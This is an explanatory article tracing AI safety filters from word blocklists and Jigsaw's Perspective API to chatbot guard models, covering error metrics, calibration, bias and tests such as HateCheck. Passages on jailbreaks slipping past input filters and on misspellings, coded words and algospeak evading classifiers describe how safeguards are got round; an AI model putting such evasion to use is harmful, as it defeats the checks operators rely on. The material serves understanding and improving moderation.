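# How language-model safety filters grew out of toxicity detectors and moderation APIs

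## How a text filter works and how its errors are counted

A safety filter is a program that runs beside a language model and checks the text going in and out, so that the company running the model can block some of it. Chatbot companies use these filters in addition to training their models to refuse certain requests. Before these chatbots existed, news sites, forums and social networks already used software to help with content moderation, which means deciding which posts to remove, block, label or pass to a human. They first used lists of forbidden words, and later services that scored comments for rudeness. Today's chatbot filters developed from that software and share much of its basic design.

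### The path of one message

A chatbot can have a filter on each side of the model. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the manual for a filtering service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes the usual order. The input filter checks the user's question first. If it flags the question, the user gets a prepared refusal instead of an answer from the model. Otherwise, the model writes an answer and the output filter checks it. If the answer is flagged, the service replaces it with the prepared message or, if the problem is personal data, masks that data. An answer that passes goes to the user unchanged.

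An output filter is needed because the input filter runs before any answer exists. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, point out that the answer to an innocent request can drift into operational detail, and that a jailbreak (a prompt written to make a model produce what its rules forbid) may get past the input filter. In both cases, the harm appears only in the output. Their filter gives each token, the word or piece of a word that a model emits at one step, a probability of being unsafe, so the service can cut an answer off partway through. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the same kind of cut-off for the models it hosts. It also says that if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error note in the response that developers can check.

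Systems can respond to a flagged message without blocking it. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, a guide to the chip maker's filtering toolkit, says an input filter can mask sensitive data or rephrase the message before the model receives it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, can leave the user's message unchanged and add to the model's standing instructions when a filter detects a likely attempt to make spam or malware, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the service re-runs flagged requests on a less capable Claude model and labels the reply to show the switch. Those checks also cover files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger them.

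The system may also record what it detects without taking any visible action. In *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS recommends this "detect mode" for testing a setting on real traffic before it affects users. As a last resort, a person reviews the case. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained reviewers read flagged conversations in context and can have the account closed. The company also notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

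### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which blocks any text containing a listed word or pattern. It is fast, and anyone can see why it blocked something. But a blocklist that includes "kill" will block a programmer's question about how to kill a process as well as a threat to kill a neighbour. *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023), a short survey of the technology, notes that blocklists are inaccurate and hard to maintain, but that many platforms still keep one for a few sensitive terms.

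A trained classifier learns from thousands of texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. It predicts the label of a new text, usually as a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold and flags any text that scores above it. Early classifiers worked from the individual words in a text, which made them easy to evade by rewording or misspelling. Later ones used embeddings, lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together, so a word could raise a text's score even if it appeared in none of the labelled examples. These classifiers still made errors on negations, such as "is not an idiot", and on insults built from harmless words, such as "your brain is a bowl of jello". Since about 2018 classifiers have mostly used larger neural networks that represent whole sentences.

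The labellers work from a written policy, but the classifier does not receive that policy as input, and enlarging the network does not change this. The classifier has to infer the rules from the labels, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, and the company must retrain it when the rules change.

The third kind of filter is a language model that receives the written policy together with the text and returns a verdict, often with its reasoning. If the operator edits the policy, the next verdict follows the new wording. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, works this way. OpenAI gives the example of a video game forum that writes a rule about posts on cheating. A language model that does this job is usually called a guard model, though many guard models have also been trained on labelled examples, so they aren't clearly separate from ordinary classifiers.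 This flexibility takes a lot of computing, and in some recent launches OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing on this kind of safety reasoning. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy.

Many operators therefore chain filters that need little compute to ones that need more. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a chain of a pattern filter, a small classifier and a larger model. Each stage can block a prompt, allow it, or pass it on when the score falls within 0.15 of the threshold. The reason to combine them is that different models fail on different prompts. Of all the errors made by two of the classifiers in that study, only 23% were common to both. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar arrangement that the company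 uses, in which a check that needs very little compute covers all traffic and sends only what it flags to a stronger one. Since a flag at the first stage only triggers a second check, that stage can tolerate more false positives.

### Counting the errors

A filter makes a false positive when it flags a harmless text and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a small guard model, describes typical false positives: prompts that used "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively, and prompts that merely mentioned a sensitive subject.

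Four measures turn these errors into numbers.

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

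Confusing the false positive rate with precision is the most common way to misjudge a filter. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 0.04% of OpenAI's own traffic concerned self-harm. At that rate, a million prompts would include 400 about self-harm. A filter with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of only 1% would catch 360 of them and miss 40, but it would also flag 9,996 of the 999,600 harmless prompts. Of its 10,356 flags, 360 would be correct, so its precision would be about 3.5%.

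That is roughly 28 wrong flags for every right one. How much this matters depends on what a flag does. It matters very little if the flag sends the prompt to a second filter. If it sends the prompt to a human reviewer, the reviewer reads about 29 conversations to find one that was rightly flagged. If it blocks the user, nearly ten thousand innocent requests are refused.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not reveal this problem. The filter in the example is 99% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.96% accurate and would miss every case. For this reason, Markov and colleagues used F1 instead of accuracy when they audited their labellers' work.

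F1 depends on how common the harm is, because precision does. On a test set of 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, the same filter catches 450 and wrongly flags 5, so its precision is 98.9% and its F1 is 0.94. On the million real prompts, where harm is much rarer, its F1 is 0.07. F1 also doesn't show whether a filter's errors are mostly missed harm or false alarms. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 of 82.9% on a public test set. A filter could reach that figure with 95% precision and 74% recall or with the two reversed, but in the second case users would have far more harmless prompts flagged.

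Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below shows the filter from the example, and the other two rows show how it might perform with a lower and a higher threshold (the rates are illustrative).

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Caught, of 400 | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 392 | 49,980 | 0.8% | 0.02 |
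| Middle | 90% | 1% | 360 | 9,996 | 3.5% | 0.07 |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 280 | about 1,000 | 22% | 0.33 |

To compare two classifiers without first agreeing on a threshold, researchers plot precision against recall at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AUPRC. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that assigns scores at random gets roughly the share of harmful texts in the data, here 0.0004. For a rare harm, a low AUPRC can therefore still be far better than chance. Users encounter the filter only at the threshold the operator chose.

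F1 would favour the high threshold in the table, but it weights precision and recall equally, and an operator may care more about one than the other. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it tuned the cybersecurity filters to fire even on requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and describes it as larger than in any earlier launch. A larger margin means the filter flags more harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. In biology, the company went further and blocked almost all requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" sent the user to a weaker model.

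Anthropic's remedy was to rewrite the rules behind the biology filter's training data and retrain the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. A new threshold can only trade false positives for false negatives, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic reports that the retrained filter still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research requests but gives no figure for the ones it misses, so it is hard to tell whether both kinds of error fell.

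A filter's false positive rate also depends on the prompts it receives. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's first filters of this type, reports a rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from a general exam-style test and 26% on questions from a much harder one. Ordinary traffic contains few questions of either kind, and the later two-stage version refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real use. At that rate, the million prompts above would produce about 500 wrong flags, and precision at the same recall would rise from 3.5% to about 42%.

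### Offensive text and harmful help

Errors are counted the same way whatever a filter is meant to detect. What filters are meant to detect has changed, but the old and new tasks are easy to confuse because the software looks so similar.

Comment moderation is meant to catch text that offends its readers. Perspective API, the comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, rates toxicity, and Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that will probably drive some people out of the discussion. Misuse prevention is meant to catch requests whose answers would help someone do harm. A toxicity filter will score an obscene rant about a parking fine above a courteous question about how to grow a dangerous pathogen, although the question matters more for preventing misuse.

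Misuse is also harder to detect from the text alone, because the danger depends on how much the answer would add to what the person asking can already do. The same knowledge often has both good and bad uses. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. OpenAI judges violent content partly by its level of detail, allowing neutral historical or educational discussion but not instructions that someone could act on. In both cases, the topic isn't enough to identify misuse, and the tone is even less useful.

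Filters for both jobs are now in use. The four standard categories in Microsoft's system are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, all of which would fit in a comment section's rules. The filters on Fable 5 that look for hacking techniques and dual-use biology are misuse classifiers, meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm whatever the tone of the request.

Five faults of the comment filters could have carried over when companies applied the technique to chatbots. The older tools gave high scores to harmless text that contained identity terms, words such as "gay" or "Muslim" that name a social group, and to text in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. They missed misspelled and coded words that a human reader would understand at once. Their categories covered insults, hate and sex but few of the harmful things a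 chatbot might help someone do. They scored each message without the conversation around it. Their training data came largely from social media and comment sections, which are a poor guide to what people type into a chatbot. Markov and colleagues found that the prompts in OpenAI's traffic were usually much longer than the texts in public datasets, and that models trained on those datasets did badly on the prompts.

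## From word lists to the Perspective API

Forums, chat rooms and online games filtered messages with blocklists long before anyone trained a classifier to do it. Scripts deleted messages that contained a listed word or overwrote the word. The crudest scripts matched listed words even inside longer ones. In April 1996 the profanity filter at AOL, an American internet provider, stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity.

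A filter that matches only whole words can catch "butt" without flagging "butter". A regular expression, which is a formula for a pattern of characters, can cover several spellings in one line. Neither technique can tell the innocent uses of a word such as "kill" from the threatening ones.

Lists also let abuse through. "Nobody would notice if you disappeared" contains no word that a forum would ban, and someone who wants to use a banned word can swap a letter for a symbol and still be understood. Adding words to catch more abuse also blocks more innocent messages. Since a word is either on the list or off it, a forum's operator has no threshold to adjust.

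### The first trained classifiers

*The History of Automated Text Moderation* traces the naive Bayes classifier, a standard statistical technique, to 1961. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, date the earliest machine-learning study of harassment to 2009. Other groups then trained classifiers on insults from a Yahoo news site, or on YouTube comments that attacked people's race, sexuality or intelligence. A team working with Yahoo's news and finance comments found that counts of short sequences of words or letters predicted abuse better than word lists that experts had compiled by hand.

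Most of these groups labelled a few thousand comments of their own, and few published them. *Ex Machina* changed that. Wulczyn worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Thain and Dixon for Jigsaw. Every Wikipedia article and user page has a talk page where editors discuss it, and Wikipedia explicitly forbids personal attacks. Because editors usually remove abuse quickly, a snapshot of the talk pages would have missed much of it, so the researchers went through the full edit history and recovered the text each edit had added. This gave them 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015.

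They first took a random sample of 37,611 of these comments, of which only 0.9% were attacks. A classifier needs more examples of attacks than that, so they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking the five comments around each block. Attacks made up 16.9% of this second sample.

Paid online crowd-workers labelled all 115,737 comments. They first had to pass a ten-question test, and they continued to get test questions as they worked. At least ten people judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment, and whether the target was the recipient or someone else. They could also mark a comment as only quoting an attack. The workers agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Other studies of online abuse had found about the same level of agreement.

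The classifier's only input was the text of one comment. The researchers left out the commenter's history and the surrounding discussion, partly so that editors and journalists could test the model by typing in examples, and partly so that it would work outside Wikipedia. Perspective later scored comments in isolation too.

The program counted the n-grams in each comment, which were runs of one or two words or of one to five characters. The researchers compared two kinds of model. Logistic regression gives every n-gram a weight and adds up the weights to get a score. A multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, can also respond to combinations of n-grams. Character n-grams did better than word n-grams with both models, probably because they handle odd spellings better.

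The form of the labels also mattered. If seven of ten workers called a comment an attack, the usual practice would have been to label it an attack and discard the other three votes. Training on the fraction, 0.7, gave better results, even at predicting the majority label. It also gave the score a clear meaning, as an estimate of the share of people who would call the comment an attack.

The best version was the neural network that used character n-grams and fractional labels, which had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.966. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless comment, so random guessing gets 0.5. Unlike the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), AUC does not depend on how rare attacks are. When attacks are rare, a filter can therefore have an excellent AUC even if many of the comments it flags are harmless.

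To find out how many human labellers the model could replace, the researchers collected twenty labels for each of 8,000 comments. For every comment, they treated ten of the labels as the truth and used between one and ten of the others as a prediction. They then scored the best logistic regression against the same truth. The second column of figures gives the rank correlation, which measures how well the predictions order the comments by the share of people who objected.

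| Prediction from | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 0.885 | 0.536 |
| 3 people | 0.955 | 0.648 |
| 5 people | 0.971 | 0.683 |
| 10 people | 0.985 | 0.711 |
| The model | 0.972 | 0.660 |

The model beat three people on both measures and roughly matched five on AUC. Part of its lead over a single person comes from the scoring. Both measures reward a finer ranking, and the model places comments on a continuous scale, while one person can only answer yes or no. The test measured agreement with crowd-workers, and Wulczyn and colleagues admitted that they knew little about these 4,053 people, who might not judge comments the way Wikipedia's editors would.

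The researchers chose a threshold of 0.425 for the whole archive because false positives and false negatives cancel out there. The number of flagged comments then roughly equals the number of real attacks, so it can be used to measure how common attacks are. Precision and recall at that threshold were both 0.63. A moderator who deleted every flagged comment would have been wrong more than a third of the time, even though the false positive rate was only 0.34%. The researchers suggested that moderators use the scores to decide which comments to look at first. This could help because, by the model's estimate, fewer than a fifth of attacks in 2015 led to a warning or a block within a week.

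### Jigsaw's datasets and contests

Jigsaw released several collections of comments for free, starting with the Wikipedia comments. Jigsaw's *Research*, a catalogue of the unit's data and papers, lists about 160,000 talk-page comments that some 5,000 crowd-workers rated for toxicity and four of its subtypes. A larger set holds about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Raters of that set also noted which social groups a comment mentioned, so that researchers could check classifiers for bias against identity terms.

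Jigsaw used each of these two datasets for a public contest on Kaggle, Google's machine-learning competition site. The first contest drew 4,500 teams, according to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), a study of how Perspective was made. The winners combined several sets of word embeddings and produced extra training text by translating comments into other languages and back. Rieder and Skop regard the contests as a cheap source of ideas for Jigsaw, a unit with only about 50 employees.

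A third contest, in 2020, supplied English training data and tested the entries on six other languages. The winning entry combined several very large models. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) is Jigsaw's paper on its own multilingual model. It estimates that the winning entry had more than five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and calls such entries infeasible in practice.

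### What Perspective was built to detect

Perspective grew out of a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video game circles. According to Rieder and Skop, the staff came away thinking that removing abuse protects speech because harassment silences people, and they found support in a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had held back from posting after seeing someone else harassed.

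Ravipati (2017), in *Google Debuts Troll-Fighting AI Tool to Moderate Online Comments*, reported the launch of the Perspective API on 27 February 2017. The tool was at an early stage, and developers had to request access. They could send it any text and decide how to use the scores. Conversation AI, the project's early web page, described one main model, for toxicity in English, and a few experimental ones. It also advised against using the scores to remove comments automatically, because the models made too many errors.

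Jigsaw calls each thing it scores an attribute. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit text. Jigsaw trained severe toxicity on the same labelled comments as toxicity, but to recognise only the ones that raters had called "very toxic". Discourse, which makes forum software, tells administrators that this attribute reacts much less to friendly swearing.

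A second set of attributes came from the *New York Times*, which gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007, with its moderators' reasons for any rejections. These attributes include attacks on the author, spam, incoherence and a general "likely to reject". They reflect how one newspaper moderated its comments. Bassey Etim, a former community editor there, told Rieder and Skop that moderators had rejected most of the comments under one broad tag, "inflammatory", and would probably have used more specific tags if they had known that a machine would learn from them.

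Crowd-workers rated the toxicity of comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Their instructions described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that either condition was enough for a rater, while Jigsaw's public definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure. If two friends swear at each other over a football match and neither is likely to leave, a rater following the instructions could fairly call their exchange toxic even though it doesn't meet the public definition.

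Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments drive people away in general. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on the site. This is a fair objection to treating the tendency to drive people away as a fixed property of a text, but time spent reading is a poor measure of who is still willing to write. In a Wikimedia survey that *Ex Machina* cites, 54% of people who had experienced harassment said they participated less in the project where it happened. Both findings can be true if bystanders find abuse entertaining while its targets withdraw. In that case, whether a comment counts as toxic depends on whose departure matters.

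### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw presents Perspective's toxicity score as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), a study of social media, interprets a score of 0.7 to mean that seven out of ten people would find the comment toxic. Jigsaw encouraged that reading with a similar example in its developer documentation. The reading would be correct for a model trained on the fraction of raters who labeled each comment toxic and used on text like its training data.

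Perspective's scores can be far off on other text. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) tested Perspective on tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election. They picked 1,000 tweets spread evenly over the range of scores and had five trained annotators judge each one using Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity. Among tweets scored at about 0.7, the probability that a majority of annotators called the tweet toxic was only about 0.2.

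One likely reason is how Jigsaw normalised the scores. Hartmann and colleagues report that it used a dataset that was half toxic and half not. If the score is a probability for that mixture, a comment scoring 0.7 is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely to come from the toxic half as from the other half. On a site where one comment in ten is toxic, the odds that a comment is toxic are 1 to 9 before scoring, and multiplying them by 2.3 gives a probability of about 21%. If only one comment in a hundred is toxic, roughly the rate of attacks on Wikipedia's talk pages, the same score gives a probability of about 2.3%. This arithmetic assumes that toxic and harmless comments on the new site resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, and they may not.

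The phrase "a reader" also covers people who disagree considerably about what is toxic. One of Vidgen's annotators found 12 toxic tweets in the thousand, and another found 103. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that fitting a classifier to individual raters improved its accuracy per person by 86%, while the gain per demographic group was 22%.

Perspective's scores still ranked comments well, with an AUC of 0.899 on the election tweets. A newspaper that wants its moderators to see the worst comments first needs only that ranking. The scores were less suited to counting toxic comments, because the total could change sharply with the threshold. Vidgen and colleagues looked at Ivan Lewis, a candidate who received about 3,700 tweets during the campaign. Two of them counted as toxic at a threshold of 0.8, and ten at 0.7.

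The score estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, not how severe it is, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled death threat.

### Hidden limits and silent changes

Long texts may have been scored wrongly for a simpler reason. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Talas and Hutchings reported in 2023 that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation does not mention. If that is right, a long comment that turned abusive after that point could pass as harmless. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) offers some indirect support, because it found that scoring whole documents ranked them differently from averaging the scores of their pieces. A cut-off would produce that result, but so would a model that handles long text badly. Lees and colleagues pretrained their multilingual model on sequences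 of at most 512 bytes, or 512 characters of plain English. That is close enough to 501 to suggest a connection, but it does not prove that the live service worked this way.

Jigsaw also retrained its models without telling every user. It numbered its releases in the early years, and Rieder and Skop mention a sixth version of the toxicity model from August 2018, but users could not request an older version. Jigsaw announced updates in an online group, where it warned that it could not cover all of them, and it published no full record of the changes. For a newspaper, retraining was mostly a benefit because the filter improved by itself. Vidgen and colleagues understood that Jigsaw calibrated the scores mainly to keep 0.8 a useful cut-off from one model to the next. Retraining was riskier for researchers because a later model could change a published result. When *On the Challenges of Using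 Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored a well-known set of prompts, about 10,000 of them moved from toxic to non-toxic.

The largest change was the multilingual model. Until then Jigsaw had trained a separate model for each language, and in February 2021 it offered six languages. On 9 December 2021 it added ten more with a single model that processes raw bytes instead of looking words up in a fixed vocabulary. Lees and colleagues pretrained this model on general web text and on 4.6 billion messages and comments, some of which Perspective's clients had sent for scoring. They then trained it on 38 million labelled comments, most of them in English.

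Across the twelve languages in the main test, the new model had an average AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.840 for a BERT-based model that Jigsaw had built and tailored to comments. The BERT-based model was slightly better in English, at 0.982 against 0.977. The new model's advantage was in other languages and in comments that mix languages. On a set of mixed-language comments from real traffic, it scored 0.902, against 0.716 for the existing Perspective service, which was at a disadvantage because it did not support all the languages involved.

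At first Jigsaw kept the languages it already served on their old models, but it planned to move them to the multilingual model. Jigsaw eventually supported 18 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. *Toxic Bias* found that the multilingual model gave German text significantly higher toxicity scores than text in other languages, and that the gap persisted in translations.

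### Who used it, and why

Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day in February 2021. Hartmann and colleagues treat this as the peak, but Jigsaw's later retrospective, *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, reports almost two billion uses a day and more than 1,000 partners.

The 2021 announcement also describes how those partners used the scores. The *New York Times* used them to sort comments for its moderators and opened about a third more articles to comments. Coral, a commenting system owned by Vox Media, warned people before they posted something likely to cause offence. In a controlled study with the newspaper group McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment after such a warning. The Portuguese publisher Cofina said it needed 60% less human moderation. FACEIT, a gaming platform, used the scores to issue warnings and bans, with human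 review only on appeal. This was close to the automated moderation that Jigsaw had warned against. FACEIT reported 20% fewer toxic messages. All these results come from Jigsaw and its customers, and the announcement describes a comparison only for the McClatchy study. Fewer FACEIT messages may have scored above the threshold because players became politer or because they had learned which words to avoid.

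Perspective was free, which mattered to small publishers and to academics with millions of posts to score. It took about a tenth of a second to return a single number, which was easy to put in a spreadsheet. Its timing also helped, because harassment was in the news and Germany passed a law in 2017 requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Hartmann and colleagues add that Google and Wikimedia lent it prestige, and that once enough studies had used Perspective, new ones had to use it too for their results to be comparable. Quality played some part. In one evaluation on real-world posts, Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still outperformed the academic models.

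Rieder and Skop also see an advantage for Google, whose business depends on an open web that people still want to visit. The service was free, but Jigsaw kept the comments that clients sent unless they opted out.

A review by Hartmann and colleagues, which first appeared in April 2026, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 83, it was a baseline to test or to compare with a new classifier. Another 50 used it to measure abuse in online discussions, 29 used it to filter training data for language models, and 61 used it to score what language models write. The remaining 18 were critiques. So 140 of the papers relied on Perspective as a measurement tool, and 90 of those concerned language models, a use that Perspective, built for comment sections, was not designed for. Some of these papers used the same scores both to train a system and to evaluate it.

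The review's main criticism is that researchers used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without checking that it was valid for those purposes. One check it cites compared Perspective's scores with human coders' labels of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Even at the best threshold, the F1 score was only 0.33. A political scientist who used the scores to track incivility would therefore have been measuring something else, though this would have mattered little to a moderator looking for rude comments.

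Hartmann and colleagues qualify their criticism of Perspective by noting that Jigsaw published training data, descriptions of its models and the results of its own bias tests, which let outsiders find faults in a way that they cannot with closed competitors. A long list of known faults is therefore not evidence that Perspective was worse than those competitors. Their review also contains little about how well Perspective served the publishers for whom Jigsaw built it.

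### The closure

In 2021 Rieder and Skop asked what would happen to the smaller organisations relying on Perspective if Google stopped the project. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February and will switch the service off on 31 December 2026. Researchers will then be unable to repeat any measurement made with it, so Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets and asked Jigsaw to release the models and the labelling guidelines. Detoxify, the most widely used open substitute, was trained on data from the three Kaggle contests, so it will continue to apply Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

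Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons for closing Perspective: advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool like it, and Jigsaw wants to work on other problems. The notice gives no figures on demand and offers no direct help with moving to another service, though it mentions that tools inspired by Perspective are available.

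## Misspellings and coded words, from 2017 to now

Someone who reads "you are rediculous" barely notices the misspelling, but a classifier can fail to recognise the word at all. Before scoring a comment, the program splits the text into units that the model has numbers for, a step called tokenisation, and a misspelling changes those units.

Early word-level classifiers kept a fixed vocabulary from their training data. It would include "ridiculous" but probably not "rediculous". The program would replace the misspelling with the same marker it used for any unknown word, such as a rare surname, so the model would have to score "you are rediculous" as "you are" followed by that marker.

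BERT, the 2018 language model behind many later classifiers, avoids unknown words by splitting rare words into common fragments called subwords. It might split "rediculous" into "red", "ic" and "ulous". These pieces have little to do with the insult, and "red" mostly occurs in text about colours. The model can learn that the three pieces together mean "ridiculous" only if its training data contains that misspelling often enough.

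Character-level models keep more of the information in a misspelled word. "Ridiculous" contains six runs of five letters, and "rediculous" shares four of them, so a model that counts such runs, like the best one in *Ex Machina*, will probably give the two words similar scores. A byte-level model receives the letters themselves as numbers. The one that Lees and colleagues built for Perspective forms blocks of one to four bytes at each position, then scores the blocks and blends them, so a wrong letter affects only the blocks near it.

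Studies from 2017 and 2018 found that small changes to a comment could sharply lower its toxicity score, even though a human reader would still immediately understand what it meant.

### HateCheck

An average score on a test set doesn't show which kinds of text a classifier gets wrong. In 2021 Paul Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck, which uses an idea from software engineering to replace the single large sample with 29 small tests, each covering one ability. They chose the abilities based on earlier research and interviews with people at civil society groups, then wrote 3,728 short English test cases. Eighteen of the tests contain hate, and eleven contain harmless text that resembles it.

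Five of the hateful tests are about spelling: swapped letters, missing letters, missing spaces, extra spaces, and digits or symbols in place of letters. The harmless tests include negated hate, such as "nobody should hate immigrants"; counter-speech, which mentions a hateful statement to condemn it; and reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with affection or pride.

The researchers tested two BERT models trained on different sets of tweets, a commercial filter called SiftNinja, and Perspective's identity attack attribute with a threshold of 0.5. SiftNinja missed most of the hateful cases, whether or not they were misspelled. Perspective flagged about nine in ten hateful cases overall and did much better than the BERT models on the misspelled ones.

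Perspective did very badly on the tests of harmless text, correctly passing only 28.4% of the reclaimed slurs, 15.6% of the counter-speech that quoted hate and 3.8% of the negated hate. The BERT models did somewhat better but stayed below 40% on each.

A model that relies heavily on particular words can be expected to make both kinds of error, missing abuse when the word is misspelled and flagging harmless text when the word is negated or quoted. Recognising more misspellings therefore does not help such a model with counter-speech. It could increase the number of false flags, because the model would also flag people who quote a disguised slur to object to it.

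These percentages don't predict error rates on a real site. The researchers wrote the cases to be difficult, many cases share a template, and the 0.5 threshold is lower than the 0.7 or 0.8 that many Perspective users chose. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages and added spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. It left out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages had no direct equivalent.

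### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence is to correct the text before scoring it, which is called normalisation. A normaliser turns symbols back into letters, closes up gaps and fixes spelling, and the classifier needs no retraining. But a correction can also create an obscenity that the writer never typed. If the normaliser replaces 4 with A and 5 with S, a message about room 455 contains a swear word. Closing the gaps in "my pen is broken" produces another obscenity, an example of the Scunthorpe problem, in which a filter finds an offensive string inside innocent text. Some changes also can't be reversed with confidence, since "b*tter" could be butter, bitter, batter or better.

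Developers can instead add misspelled examples to the training data. This works, but a model can overfit to them. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained models on some of HateCheck's cases and found that the gains mostly carried over to tests of the same class, while performance on ordinary hate speech data fell.

OpenAI had a similar problem after it added HateCheck cases to its own classifier's training data. The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, and Markov and colleagues found that the model could then flag the phrase alone as hate. In some of the hateful examples, the model should have learned from a verb or noun of violence, but that word was misspelled. The classifier was weak on typos, so it may have learned from the words it could recognise instead.

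The third defence is to build the model on characters or bytes. Lees and colleagues tested their byte-level model on English comments in which they had randomly replaced up to half of the letters with look-alikes. On clean text, the byte-level model, a subword model called mT5, the BERT-based model and the existing Perspective service did about equally well. All four got worse as the misspellings increased, but the byte-level model did best at every level.

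The researchers then gave two of the models extra training on comments with 30% of the letters replaced. The byte-level model recovered fully, to an AUC of 0.860. The subword model reached 0.845, about two points below its score on clean text. The extra training therefore closed most of the gap between the two designs, at least for this kind of misspelling. Lees and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a realistic sample of how people disguise words.

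Processing text as bytes takes more computing time than processing it as subwords because the input is longer. "Ridiculous", for example, is ten bytes but perhaps one subword. Jigsaw shortened the sequence inside the network and removed the part that generates text, which together raised training speed from 18.3 to 32.9 steps a second. The larger version that it deployed still took about 200 milliseconds per comment in the new languages, twice Perspective's usual time.

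Handling misspellings better also did little to help models detect veiled hostility. On a collection of microaggressions, insults that contain no offensive word, the best byte-level model had an AUC of 0.607, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, even after training on similar examples.

### Algospeak

Since about 2020, much of the deliberate misspelling on social media has come from people who are not trying to abuse anyone. They write "seggs" for sex or "unalive" for suicide because they believe a filter suppresses the usual word. These substitutes are called algospeak, and people associate them mostly with TikTok.

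Klug, Steen and Yurechko, in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, studied why people use algospeak. They interviewed 19 creators in 2022, whom they found by searching the app for known algospeak terms. Several made videos about sex education or LGBTQ+ life. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said that TikTok had taken down a video for harassment because it contained the written word "harassment", but had left up videos in which she partly blanked out the word.

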